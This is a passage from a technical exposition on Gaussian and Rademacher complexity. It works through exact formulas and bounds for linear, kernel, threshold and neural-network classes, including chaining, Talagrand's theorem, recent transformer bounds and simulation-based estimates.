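The formula implies $\mathbb E[\chi_d]\,\mathbb E[\chi_{d+1}] = d$, so we can also find these means without the gamma function. Starting from 0.798 for one feature, the mean for two is $1/0.798 = 1.253$ and the mean for three is $2/1.253 = 1.596$. Since the means increase with $d$, the identity also implies that $\mathbb E[\chi_d]$ lies between $\sqrt{d-1}$ and $\sqrt d$. The complexity therefore grows like $2B\sqrt{d/n}$. If an analyst doubles the number of features and keeps the same limit $B$, they need about twice as many observations to keep the complexity the same.

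The growth is faster if each weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 independently of the others. For a fixed draw of the noise, the best choice gives every weight the sign of its own coordinate of $\sum g_i x_i$, and the score is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Averages add whether or not the coordinates are independent, so for any features, correlated or not,

$$\hat G_n = \frac2n\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\sum_{j=1}^d\left(\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

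For ten features with average square 1, this comes to 1.60, against 0.62 for the class whose weight vector has length at most 1.

### Kernel classes and the trace bound

When the features are correlated, the vector $\sum g_i x_i$ no longer has independent coordinates, and its average length seldom has an elementary formula. The same difficulty arises for kernel methods. A kernel is a function $k(x, x')$ that equals the inner product of two feature vectors, $\Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(x')$. It lets an analyst use very many features, even infinitely many, without computing them. The model class consists of the functions $w \cdot \Phi(x)$ with the length of $w$ at most $B$. Ordinary linear predictors are the case $k(x, x') = x \cdot x'$.

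The supremum is again $B$ times a length, and the squared length of $\sum g_i\Phi(x_i)$ is a double sum of kernel values. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix with entries $k(x_i, x_j)$, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes. Rotating the noise to line up with these axes does not change its distribution. So, with $h_1, \dots, h_n$ independent standard normal variables,

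$$\hat G_n = \frac{2B}{n}\,\mathbb E\left[\Big(\sum_{i,j} g_i g_j\, k(x_i, x_j)\Big)^{1/2}\right] = \frac{2B}{n}\,\mathbb E\left[\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j h_j^2\Big)^{1/2}\right].$$

A computer can evaluate this expectation by simulation. Bartlett and Mendelson replace it by a simpler bound. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and the average of $\sum\lambda_j h_j^2$ is the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the trace of $K$, the sum of its diagonal entries. This gives the trace bound,

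$$\hat G_n \le \frac{2B}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n k(x_i, x_i)\right)^{1/2}.$$

The trace bound exceeds the exact value by a factor of at most $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.253$, or about 25 percent.

1. Divide each eigenvalue by the trace to get weights $p_j = \lambda_j/\operatorname{tr} K$. They are non-negative and add up to 1.
2. The square root is a concave function, so the square root of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the square roots: $\big(\sum p_j h_j^2\big)^{1/2} \ge \sum p_j |h_j|$.
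3. Averaging over the noise, the right-hand side becomes $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, because each $|h_j|$ has that average and the weights add up to 1.
4. Multiplying by $\frac{2B}{n}\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} K}$ shows that the exact complexity is at least $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the trace bound.

The worst case occurs when $K$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, as it does for a single feature. The bound tightens as more eigenvalues matter. To see by how much, we can use the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of a smooth function of standard normal variables to the average squared length of its gradient. For the function $\big(\sum\lambda_j h_j^2\big)^{1/2}$, the squared gradient is never longer than the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$. Its variance is the trace minus the square of its mean, so the mean is at least $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}K - \lambda_{\max}}$. Writing $r = \operatorname{tr}K/\lambda_{\max}$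 for the effective rank, we get

$$\frac{\text{trace bound}}{\text{exact value}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 1/r}}.$$

The excess is at most 5.4 percent for $r = 10$ and 0.5 percent for $r = 100$. For $r$ below about 2.75, the 25 percent limit is tighter. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) applies the Poincaré inequality to random lengths of this kind in its study of predictors that fit their training data perfectly.

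Correlation between features changes the complexity but not the trace bound. Suppose two features have average square 1 and correlation 0.9, as neighboring values of a slowly moving series might. The non-zero eigenvalues of $K$ are then $1.9n$ and $0.1n$, and the prediction vectors fill an ellipse. The perimeter of the ellipse gives a complexity of 0.234 for $B = 1$, compared with 0.251 if the features were uncorrelated. The trace bound is 0.283 in both cases, which is 21 percent too large with the correlation and 13 percent too large without it.

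The Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between $x$ and $x'$ and equals 1 when they coincide, so the trace is always $n$. With $B = 1$, the trace bound is 0.2 for any 100 inputs, and the exact complexity lies between 0.160 and 0.2. It is close to 0.160 if the inputs nearly coincide and close to 0.2 if they are far apart relative to the kernel's width.

The trace bound still holds with random signs in place of normal noise, but it can be looser. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) proves that the complexity is at least $1/\sqrt2$ times the trace bound, so the bound is at most about 41 percent too large. Two observations of a single feature, equal to 1 in both, reach this limit. The sum of two random signs is 0 half the time and 2 or −2 otherwise, so its average absolute value is 1, while the trace bound is $\sqrt2$.

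Other quadratic limits on the weights reduce to the same case, because the constraint $w^\top A w \le 1$ for a fixed positive definite matrix $A$ gives a kernel class with $k(x, x') = x^\top A^{-1}x'$ and $B = 1$. Tulabandhula and Rudin (2014), in *Generalization Bounds for Learning with Linear, Polygonal, Quadratic and Conic Side Knowledge*, study classes with two such constraints, which have no exact formula. They enclose the allowed weights in a single ellipsoid and apply the trace bound for random signs. Their lower bound is smaller than this upper bound by a factor that includes $\log n$, which they attribute mainly to converting between Gaussian and Rademacher complexity. For a single ellipsoid with normal noise, the proof above does not introduce this factor.

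### A limit on the sum of absolute weights

Many methods that aim to use only a few features, the lasso among them, limit the sum of the absolute weights, $\sum|w_j| \le B$. The allowed weights form a shape whose corners put the whole budget $B$ or $-B$ on a single feature. The best score therefore occurs at a corner, and equals $\frac{2B}{n}$ times the largest absolute coordinate of $\sum g_i x_i$. For uncorrelated features with average square 1,

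$$\hat G_n = \frac{2B}{\sqrt n}\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{j \le d}|h_j|\Big].$$

For two features, the identity $\max(|h_1|, |h_2|) = \frac12(|h_1 + h_2| + |h_1 - h_2|)$ gives the exact average of the maximum. The sum and the difference are both normal with variance 2, so each has an average absolute value of $2/\sqrt\pi$. The maximum has the same average, about 1.13, so the complexity is 0.226 for $B = 1$.

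For more features, the average maximum is a single integral that a computer evaluates easily. The table compares the three kinds of limit, each with $B = 1$ and uncorrelated features of average square 1. Multiplying an entry by $2/\sqrt n$ gives the complexity.

| Limit on the weights | $d = 1$ | $d = 2$ | $d = 5$ | $d = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values at most 1 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.57 | 1.88 |
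| Length at most 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.13 | 3.08 |
| Each weight between −1 and 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.99 | 7.98 |

The first row grows only like the square root of $\log d$, so a class with an absolute-sum limit can have many features with little increase in complexity. General upper bounds grow at the same rate but are looser. When every feature takes only the values 1 and −1, the bound that Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari prove in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction* replaces the average maximum with $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$. This is 1.67 for two features, 48 percent too large, and 2.45 for ten, 30 percent too large.

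In their proof for this class, Bartlett and Mendelson take the maximum over the features without absolute values, which leaves out the negative corners. For two uncorrelated features, this would halve the answer from 1.13 to 0.56. Their bound depends only on the distances between features, so it is zero when all the features are identical, even though the class then has the same complexity as a class with a single coefficient. Including the negative of each feature in the maximum corrects the error. Kabluchko and colleagues show that the largest absolute value of $d$ independent normal variables has nearly the same average as the largest of $2d$ independent normal variables. For ten features the averages are 1.88 and 1.87, so published tables of the normal maximum give a good approximation.

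### Thresholds and monotone functions

A threshold function outputs 1 if the input is at least some cutoff $c$ and 0 otherwise. On $n$ different inputs, thresholds produce $n + 1$ different prediction vectors, one for each possible number of inputs at or above the cutoff. When the vectors are ordered by this number, each differs from the next in only one entry, which makes the average maximum computable.

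Number the inputs from largest to smallest. The threshold that includes exactly the $k$ largest has the score $\frac2n S_k$, where $S_k = g_1 + \dots + g_k$ and $S_0 = 0$. As $k$ increases, $S_k$ moves up or down by an independent normal step, which makes it a random walk. The signed complexity is $\frac2n$ times the average of the walk's maximum, $M_n = \max(0, S_1, \dots, S_n)$. Frank Spitzer published a general identity for such maxima in 1956, and the part needed here is

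$$\mathbb E[M_n] = \mathbb E[M_{n-1}] + \frac1n\,\mathbb E[\max(0, S_n)].$$

The proof compares walks that end above zero with walks that do not.

1. If $S_n \le 0$, the last position cannot raise the maximum above what it was, so $M_n = M_{n-1}$.
2. If $S_n > 0$, the maximum is positive, and we can write it as the first step $g_1$ plus the maximum of the walk that starts afresh from the second step.
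3. The steps are interchangeable and $S_n$ does not depend on their order. Over walks with $S_n > 0$, the first step therefore contributes $1/n$ of what $S_n$ contributes, which is $\frac1n\mathbb E[\max(0, S_n)]$.
4. For the same reason, the maximum of the fresh walk, which has $n - 1$ steps, contributes exactly what $M_{n-1}$ would over the same walks. Adding the two cases gives the identity.

Since $S_i$ is normal with variance $i$, the average of $\max(0, S_i)$ is $\sqrt{i/(2\pi)}$. Applying the identity repeatedly gives

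$$\hat G_n^{\,s} = \frac2n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{\sqrt i}.$$

At $n = 100$ the sum is 18.59, the average maximum is 7.42, and the complexity is 0.148. Alfi, Coccetti and colleagues derived the same average maximum in *Exact Results for the Roughness of a Finite Size Random Walk* to study stock prices within a single trading day, where there are too few steps for the usual large-sample approximations. Comtet and Majumdar showed in *Precise Asymptotics for a Random Walker's Maximum* that for large $n$ the average maximum is close to $\sqrt{2n/\pi} - 0.583$, which gives 7.40 at $n = 100$.

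The class containing only the constants 0 and 1 has signed complexity 0.080. Adding every function that switches from 0 to 1 at some input multiplies this by 1.86, and the factor approaches 2 as $n$ grows.

The non-decreasing functions with values between 0 and 1 are a much richer class than the thresholds, but they have the same complexity, 0.148. On the ordered inputs, any such function is a weighted average of thresholds, where the weight of each threshold is the size of the function's jump at that input, and taking weighted averages does not change the complexity. For non-decreasing functions with values between −1 and 1, the complexity is twice as large, 0.297, by the rules for scaling and shifting a class. For all functions with values in this range, it is 1.60.

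These values are for the signed version. The version with absolute value bars requires the average of the largest $|S_k|$, which Spitzer's identity does not give. It is at most twice the signed version, because each class contains the zero function. If some inputs are equal, fewer cutoffs give different predictions, and the formula is an upper bound.

### Classes defined through the sample

A linear class can be defined by the size of its fitted values. Suppose it contains every weight vector for which the average square of $w \cdot x_i$ over the sample is at most 1. The prediction vectors then fill a ball of radius $\sqrt n$ in a $d$-dimensional space, whatever the correlations between the features. The complexity is exactly $\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\mathbb E[\chi_d]$, and the definition doesn't require choosing a limit $B$.

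The risk bounds built on Gaussian complexity do not hold for this class because it changes with the data. Their proofs swap observations between the sample and a hypothetical second sample, which is valid only if the swap leaves the class unchanged. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets* (2024) identifies the failure of this step as one of the main obstacles to tight bounds for data-dependent classes.

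The problem has practical consequences. Suppose one feature equals 1 on days when a central bank holds an emergency meeting and 0 on other days, and the sample contains no such meeting. The fitted values do not depend on that feature's weight, so the class allows any weight. The computed complexity stays small, but the forecast on the next meeting day can be wrong by any amount.

*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) describes the straightforward remedy of replacing the class with the union of the classes that all possible samples would produce. This does not help for the class just described. If the inputs can be arbitrarily close to zero, every weight vector is admissible for some sample, so the union contains all linear predictors and has infinite complexity.

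The practical rule is to fix the class before looking at the data. An analyst may compute the complexity on the observed inputs but may not use them to decide which predictors belong to the class. Rescaling the features to unit variance with the sample's own standard deviations breaks the rule, because a limit on the rescaled weights then defines a class that depends on the data. The analyst can take the scales from an earlier period instead. Setting $B$ equal to the length of the fitted weight vector also breaks the rule. Tulabandhula and Rudin limit the size of the predictions on a separate set of unlabeled points, which gives a fixed class if the points and the limit are set in advance.

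A kernel method fits a function of the form $\sum\alpha_i k(x_i, x)$, with one term for each observation, so the predictor depends on the sample. Bartlett and Mendelson place all of these functions inside the class of functions $w \cdot \Phi(x)$ with the length of $w$ at most $B$. That class is the same for every sample, so the bounds apply.

### The formulas side by side

The last column gives the complexity at $n = 100$ with $B = 1$, for features with average square 1 that are uncorrelated unless the table states otherwise.

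| Class | Version | Exact complexity | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient in [−1, 1] | Both | $\frac2n\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\big(\sum x_i^2\big)^{1/2}$ | Average square 1 | 0.160 |
| Two functions | Signed | $\frac{2}{n\sqrt{2\pi}}\,D_{12}$ | Constants 0 and 1 | 0.080 |
| Three functions | Signed | $\frac{1}{n\sqrt{2\pi}}(D_{12}+D_{13}+D_{23})$ | Uncorrelated, outputs ±1 | 0.169 |
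| Any class in a plane | Signed | $\frac{P}{n\sqrt{2\pi}}$ | Constants from −1 to 1 | 0.160 |
| Each of $d$ weights in [−1, 1] | Both | $\frac2n\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\sum_j\big(\sum_i x_{ij}^2\big)^{1/2}$ | $d = 2$ | 0.319 |
| Weight vector of length at most $B$ | Both | $\frac{2B}{\sqrt n}\,\mathbb E[\chi_d]$ | $d = 2$ | 0.251 |
| Kernel class | Both | $\frac{2B}{n}\,\mathbb E\big[(\sum\lambda_j h_j^2)^{1/2}\big]$ | Two features, correlation 0.9 | 0.234 |
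| Sum of absolute weights at most $B$ | Both | $\frac{2B}{\sqrt n}\,\mathbb E\big[\max_j\lvert h_j\rvert\big]$ | $d = 2$ | 0.226 |
| Thresholds; non-decreasing functions in [0, 1] | Signed | $\frac{2}{n\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_{i=1}^n i^{-1/2}$ | All inputs different | 0.148 |

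## Bounding or simulating the complexity when no formula exists

Most model classes have no exact formula for their Gaussian complexity. An analyst can calculate an upper bound, or estimate the complexity by simulating random noise and searching the class for the predictor that best matches it. An upper bound is safe to use because overstating the complexity only loosens the limit on risk, but it may be several times too large. Simulation comes close to the exact value if the search finds the best match. A computer can do this exactly for short lists of predictors and for linear predictors with simple limits on their weights. It usually can't for decision trees and neural networks, so the analyst has to rely on bounds.

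### The largest of finitely many normal variables

Nearly all the bounds rest on one inequality. Let $Z_1, \dots, Z_k$ be jointly normal variables with mean zero. Take the distance between two of them to be the standard deviation of their difference, and let $D$ be the largest such distance. Then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{j \le k} Z_j\Big] \le D\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

1. Since $Z_1$ averages zero, subtracting it from every variable does not change the average maximum. Each difference $Z_j - Z_1$ is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most $D$.
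2. Write $m$ for the average maximum and take any $\lambda > 0$. The exponential function is convex, so $e^{\lambda m}$ is at most the average of $e^{\lambda \max_j (Z_j - Z_1)}$. The largest of $k$ positive numbers is at most their sum, and the average of $e^{\lambda Y}$ for a normal $Y$ with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ is $e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2}$. Therefore $e^{\lambda m} \le k\,e^{\lambda^2 D^2/2}$.
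3. Taking logarithms gives $m \le \frac{\ln k}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda D^2}{2}$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2 \ln k}/D$, where it equals $D\sqrt{2\ln k}$.

Without the subtraction, the same argument shows that the maximum of $k$ normal variables with mean zero and standard deviations of at most $s$ is on average at most $s\sqrt{2\ln k}$. Lecture notes from Princeton University show that this bound is essentially sharp for independent variables but can be far too large for strongly dependent ones.

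In a class of $k$ predictors, each predictor has one variable, the sum over the observations of noise times prediction. The distance between two variables is the Euclidean distance between their prediction vectors. If $D$ is the largest such distance, the signed complexity is at most $\frac2n D\sqrt{2\ln k}$. For 1,000 predictors that always output 1 or −1 and are uncorrelated on 1,000 observations, any two prediction vectors are $\sqrt{2000}$ apart, so the bound is 0.33, while the exact value is 0.205.

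### Comparing one class with another

Slepian's inequality compares two lists of zero-mean normal variables, $X_1, \dots, X_k$ and $Y_1, \dots, Y_k$. Suppose that each $X_j$ has the same variance as $Y_j$, and that no two of the $X$ variables are further apart than the corresponding two $Y$ variables. Then the largest $X$ is no more likely than the largest $Y$ to exceed any given level $u$. The lecture notes *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) summarize this by saying that larger distances make for a stochastically larger maximum. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality, which we met in the comparison with Rademacher complexity, drops the condition on the variances but compares only the average maxima.

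We can use it to tighten the bound we just proved. Let the $Y$ variables be independent with variance $D^2/2$, so that every pair is exactly $D$ apart. Then the average maximum of any list with largest distance $D$ is at most $\frac{D}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{2\ln k} = D\sqrt{\ln k}$, which is 29 percent below the earlier bound. For the 1,000 predictors, the new bound is 0.235.

The inequality also covers functions of predictions. Suppose we pass every prediction through a function $\varphi$ whose slope never exceeds $L$, such as a loss. Two prediction vectors then end up at most $L$ times as far apart as before, so the signed complexity grows by a factor of at most $L$. If $\varphi$ combines the outputs of several predictors, one from each of the classes $\mathcal F_1, \dots, \mathcal F_m$, and changes by at most $L$ times the distance its inputs move, then

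$$\hat G_n^{\,s}(\varphi \circ \mathcal F) \le L\sum_{j=1}^m \hat G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal F_j).$$

Bartlett and Mendelson prove this with $2L$ in place of $L$ because their comparison lemma has a factor of 2. *Moment Inequalities for Suprema of Gaussian Random Processes* (2025) states the Sudakov–Fernique inequality without that factor, so $L$ is enough for the signed version. The version with absolute value bars holds with $2L$ if $\varphi$ is zero when all its inputs are zero.

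### Nets and chaining

The maximal inequality gives infinity for a class with infinitely many members. The usual way around this is to approximate the class by a finite list. Measure the gap between two predictors by the root-mean-square difference of their predictions on the sample. An $\varepsilon$-net is a set of members such that every predictor in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them, and the covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest such net. Replacing a predictor by its nearest net member changes its score by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average over the noise. If no predictor has a root-mean-square size above 1, then

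$$\hat G_n^{\,s} \le 2\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

for every $\varepsilon$, and the analyst can pick the $\varepsilon$ that gives the smallest value.

One test case is the class of linear predictors with ten uncorrelated features of average square 1 and a weight vector of length at most 1. With 1,000 observations, its exact complexity is 0.195. The Princeton notes prove that $N(\varepsilon) \le (3/\varepsilon)^{10}$ for this class, and the best choice, $\varepsilon \approx 0.033$, gives a bound of 0.67. For $d$ features, the bound shrinks like $\sqrt{d\ln n/n}$ and the exact value like $\sqrt{d/n}$.

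Chaining removes the extra logarithm by using nets of every precision at once.

1. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between two predictors in the class. Start from any one predictor, $f_0$, and for each $k = 1, 2, \dots$ take the smallest net of precision $\Delta/2^k$, with $N_k$ members.
2. Connect $f_0$ to each predictor $f$ through a chain $f_0, f_1, f_2, \dots$, where $f_k$ is the member of the $k$-th net nearest to $f$. The score of $f$ minus the score of $f_0$ is the sum of the changes along the chain.
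3. The step from $f_{k-1}$ to $f_k$ covers a gap of at most $3\Delta/2^k$, and at most $N_k^2$ different steps are possible. By the maximal inequality, the largest change at this step averages at most $\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{2^k}\sqrt{\ln N_k}$.
4. Adding up the steps and comparing the sum with the area under a curve gives Dudley's integral,

$$\hat G_n^{\,s} \le \frac{24}{\sqrt n}\int_0^{\Delta}\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}\;d\varepsilon.$$

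For the linear class with $d$ features, Dudley's integral gives a bound of about $34\sqrt{d/n}$, which shrinks at the right rate. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 18* reports the same gain for a class of VC dimension $\nu$, where the integral gives $\sqrt{\nu/n}$ and a simpler argument gives $\sqrt{\nu\ln n/n}$. But the constant 34 is large. With ten features and 1,000 observations, the bound is 3.4, although no class of predictors with root-mean-square size at most 1 can have a complexity above 2. The cruder single-net bound is smaller at any practical sample size. Dudley's integral is useful for finding how complexity grows with the sample and the number of parameters, but much less useful for computing a penalty.

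### Talagrand's theorem

Dudley's integral can also have the wrong growth rate. *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (Guédon and Prochno, 2024) compares it with Sudakov's lower bound. If we plot $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$ against $\varepsilon$, Dudley's upper bound is proportional to the area under the curve, and Sudakov's lower bound is proportional to the area of the largest rectangle that fits under it. The true complexity can lie anywhere between the two bounds, because covering numbers alone do not determine it.

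Ellipsoids are a simple case in which Dudley's integral overestimates the complexity. Take linear predictors with a weight vector of length at most 1 and $d$ uncorrelated features, the $j$-th with root-mean-square size $1/\sqrt j$. By the trace bound, the complexity is at most $\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1d}$, which grows like $\sqrt{\ln d}$. For this class $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$ is at least a constant times $1/\varepsilon$ until $\varepsilon$ falls to about $1/\sqrt d$, so Dudley's integral grows like $\ln d$.

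The excess arises because the integral charges every predictor, at each precision, for the worst-placed predictor in the class. Michel Talagrand's remedy is to add up the gaps along each predictor's own chain before taking the worst case. Choose sets $T_0, T_1, T_2, \dots$ of predictors, where $T_0$ has one member and $T_k$ has at most $2^{2^k}$. Let $d(f, T_k)$ be the gap between $f$ and the nearest member of $T_k$, and define

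$$\gamma_2 = \inf_{(T_k)}\;\sup_{f \in \mathcal F}\;\sum_{k=0}^\infty 2^{k/2}\,d(f, T_k),$$

where the infimum is over all choices of the sets. Dudley's bound is equivalent to taking the supremum separately for each $k$. Talagrand proved in 1985, confirming a conjecture of Xavier Fernique, that there are universal constants $c$ and $C$ such that

$$\frac{c\,\gamma_2}{\sqrt n} \le \hat G_n^{\,s} \le \frac{C\,\gamma_2}{\sqrt n}$$

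for every class. With the best choice of sets, then, chaining is exact up to a constant factor.

Those sets are hard to find. *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity II* (2016) points out that the theorem guarantees that good ones exist but does not explain how to construct them. *A Bayesian Proof and Interpretation of Talagrand's Majorizing Measure Theorem* (2026) proves the theorem by comparing the errors of two estimators of a signal in normal noise, without a combinatorial construction. For a numerical value, the trace bound or the structural results below usually work better.

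### Building large classes from small ones

Bartlett and Mendelson note that maximizing over a class is hard in most practical cases, but that many large classes are combinations of simple ones. Taking weighted averages of predictors does not change the complexity, and adding predictors from two classes adds the classes' signed complexities. The rule for functions of several predictors extends these results to decision trees and neural networks.

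Let $h_1, \dots, h_m$ be classifiers with outputs 1 or −1, and let a fixed logical rule combine their outputs into a single output of 1 or −1. Any change in the outputs of the $h_j$ moves them a distance of at least 2, and the combined output moves at most 2, so the rule satisfies the condition with $L = 1$. The signed complexity of the combined class is therefore at most the sum of the signed complexities of the classes the $h_j$ come from.

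**Decision trees.** A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which assigns the label. An input reaches a given leaf if it passes each test along the way, so membership of a leaf is a logical combination of at most $d$ tests in a tree of depth $d$. Bartlett and Mendelson use this to bound the difference between a tree's error rate and its training error. Apart from a confidence term, the bound is

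$$\sum_{\text{leaves } \ell}\min\big(p_\ell,\; c\,d\,G_n(\mathcal H)\big),$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the class of tests, $p_\ell$ is the share of training examples that reach leaf $\ell$ and get the right label there, and $c$ is a constant they do not specify. A leaf that holds few examples thus costs no more than its share. Suppose that $c\,d\,G_n(\mathcal H)$ is 0.02 and a tree has 100 leaves, ten with shares of 9 percent and ninety with shares of 0.1 percent. The sum is 0.29, whereas charging 0.02 for every leaf would give 2.

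**Neural networks.** A two-layer network computes $\sum_i w_i\,s(v_i \cdot x)$. Each hidden unit applies a squashing function $s$, such as the hyperbolic tangent, to a weighted sum of the $d$ inputs. Suppose $s$ has slope at most $L$ and satisfies $s(-u) = -s(u)$, the absolute values of the $w_i$ add up to at most 1, and those of the entries of each $v_i$ add up to at most $B$.

1. The network's output is a weighted average of hidden units and their negatives, so the whole class has the same complexity as a single hidden unit.
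2. The squashing function multiplies the complexity by at most $L$.
3. What remains is a linear class with an absolute-sum limit, so the maximal inequality applies with $2d$ variables, one for each input and one for its negative.

Together these steps give

$$\hat G_n \le \frac{2LB}{n}\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}\;\max_{j}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

With ten inputs of average square 1, $L = B = 1$ and 1,000 observations, the bound is 0.155, whatever the number of hidden units. Bartlett and Mendelson's published version leaves out the negatives in step 3, an error carried over from their linear bound. Follain and Bach (2024), in *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation*, count both signs in their maximum over features and get the factor $\ln(2d)$.

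Each further layer with the same limits multiplies the bound by $LB$. If $LB = 2$, ten more layers make it 1,024 times as large.

### Recent bounds for larger models

This growth with depth is a central problem for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, prove a bound that avoids it for weight matrices of low rank. They split each weight matrix into a low-rank part with the large singular values and a small remainder, cover the two parts with separate nets, and combine the nets with a version of Dudley's integral. For a simplified transformer with $h$ layers, width $N$ and weight matrices of rank at most $r$, the gap between risk and training error is at most of order

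$$\sqrt{\frac{r\,h\,N}{n}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. Earlier bounds had a factor that could grow exponentially with $h$. The analyst may choose the measure of matrix size after training, separately for each matrix, because the bound holds for all the choices at once.

With rank 64, 12 layers and width 768, the expression still exceeds 1 until there are about 590,000 training examples, even without the constants. Sakai and Imaizumi say that the absolute bounds are probably too large to be informative at the scales they studied. In their measurements on trained models, their leading factor rose more slowly with depth and width than the factor in an earlier bound.

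Mohammadigohari, Di Fatta and colleagues (2026), in *Brownian Kernel Ladders*, bound the cost of choosing among several classes, which is closer to the problem of model order. They study $M$ kernel classes, each with a weight vector of length at most $r$. For inputs of length at most 1, the complexity of all the classes together, on the $2/n$ scale, is at most

$$\frac{2r}{\sqrt n}\big(1 + \sqrt{2\ln M}\big).$$

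The factor in brackets is 1 for a single class, 3.1 for ten and 4.7 for 1,000, so the penalty grows slowly as the list of candidates gets longer. The analyst must choose the list without looking at the sample.

Both bounds shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, as bounds from Gaussian complexity typically do. According to *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026), variants that focus on predictors with small training error can reach $1/n$.

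### Simulating the complexity

When a computer can find the best member of the class, four steps estimate the empirical Gaussian complexity.

1. Draw $n$ independent standard normal numbers $g_1, \dots, g_n$.
2. Find the predictor in the class with the largest $\left|\sum_i g_i f(x_i)\right|$, and multiply this value by $2/n$. For the signed version, leave out the absolute value.
3. Repeat with fresh noise, $K$ times in all.
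4. Average the $K$ scores.

If all predictions lie between −1 and 1, even one draw is fairly accurate. Moving the noise vector by a distance $a$ changes $\sum g_i f(x_i)$ by at most $a$ times the length of the prediction vector, which is at most $\sqrt n$. The score of every predictor, and so the best score, changes by at most $2a/\sqrt n$. Guédon and Prochno quote the standard result for such functions: if a function of independent standard normal variables never changes by more than the distance its input moves, it lies within $t$ of its mean except with probability at most $2e^{-t^2/2}$. Therefore

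$$P\left(\left|\text{score from one draw} - \hat G_n\right| \ge \frac{2t}{\sqrt n}\right) \le 2e^{-t^2/2}.$$

At the 95 percent confidence level, $t$ is 2.72, so one draw is within 0.17 of the complexity with 1,000 observations and within 0.05 with 12,150. For predictions between $-b$ and $b$, these margins are multiplied by $b$.

An error margin of 0.17 is small compared with the maximum complexity of 1.60 but large compared with the complexity of the constant predictors, which is 0.05 at 1,000 observations. Averaging $K$ draws reduces the margin to $2t/\sqrt{nK}$, so 100 draws reduce it to 0.017. To keep a risk bound valid, the analyst should add this margin to the estimate and include its failure probability in $\delta$. More draws do not reduce the difference between the empirical complexity and its average over samples of inputs, because that difference depends on the data.

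### Relabelling for classifiers

For classifiers, an ordinary training program can search for the largest correlation if we use random signs instead of normal noise, because the signs act as random labels. Koltchinskii's penalty, the largest correlation between random signs and the classifier's errors, is computed this way. Lozano's *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization* gives the calculation for each class.

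1. Flip the label of each training example with probability one half.
2. Fit a classifier to the new labels by minimizing the number of errors.
3. Fit another classifier to the opposite of the new labels.
4. For each of the two, add up the random signs at the examples where the classifier disagrees with the *original* label, divide by $n$ and take the absolute value. The penalty is the larger result.

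Step 3 is necessary because the quantity inside the absolute value can be large and positive or large and negative. The calculation requires two extra fits per class, and Lozano shows that one set of random signs is enough for the penalty to be close to its average with high probability.

We can also estimate the Rademacher complexity from the error rate on random labels. If the best classifier gets a fraction $e$ of them wrong, its score with the $2/n$ scaling is $2(1 - 2e)$. An error rate of 40 percent gives 0.4, and a class that can fit any labels gives 2. For Gaussian complexity, we use the sign of $g_i$ as the label and weight an error at observation $i$ by $|g_i|$.

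This shortcut does not work for least squares. Regressing the noise on the inputs finds the predictor closest to the noise, which generally does not have the largest sum of products, so its score is too low.

### When the search stops early

No predictor that the search finds can score above the true maximum, so if the search stops short of the best predictor, the estimate is too low and the risk bound built on it may not hold. Suppose the best classifier in a class gets 40 percent of the random labels wrong, but the training program stops at one that gets 45 percent wrong. The estimated complexity is then 0.2 instead of 0.4. More draws do not correct this, because the error has the same direction in every draw.

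The mistake can also bias the choice of order toward models that are too complex, because larger classes are usually harder to search and their complexity is likely to be underestimated by more. Lozano tested the method on a problem in which classifiers label intervals of a line, partly because an algorithm can find the exact minimum there in reasonable time. In many other problems the search is intractable, and local minima would have obscured the results.

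There are two ways to avoid underestimating the complexity. For a linear class with convex limits on the weights, many optimization programs report an upper limit on the maximum along with the best value found, and the analyst can average those upper limits. For other classes, the analyst can search a larger class that contains the original and whose maximum is easier to find. For instance, if a program cannot find the best linear forecaster with at most three non-zero weights, the analyst can drop the limit on the number of non-zero weights and keep the limit on the length of the weight vector. The larger class is at least as complex, so the risk bound still holds.

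## From complexity to a confidence bound on risk

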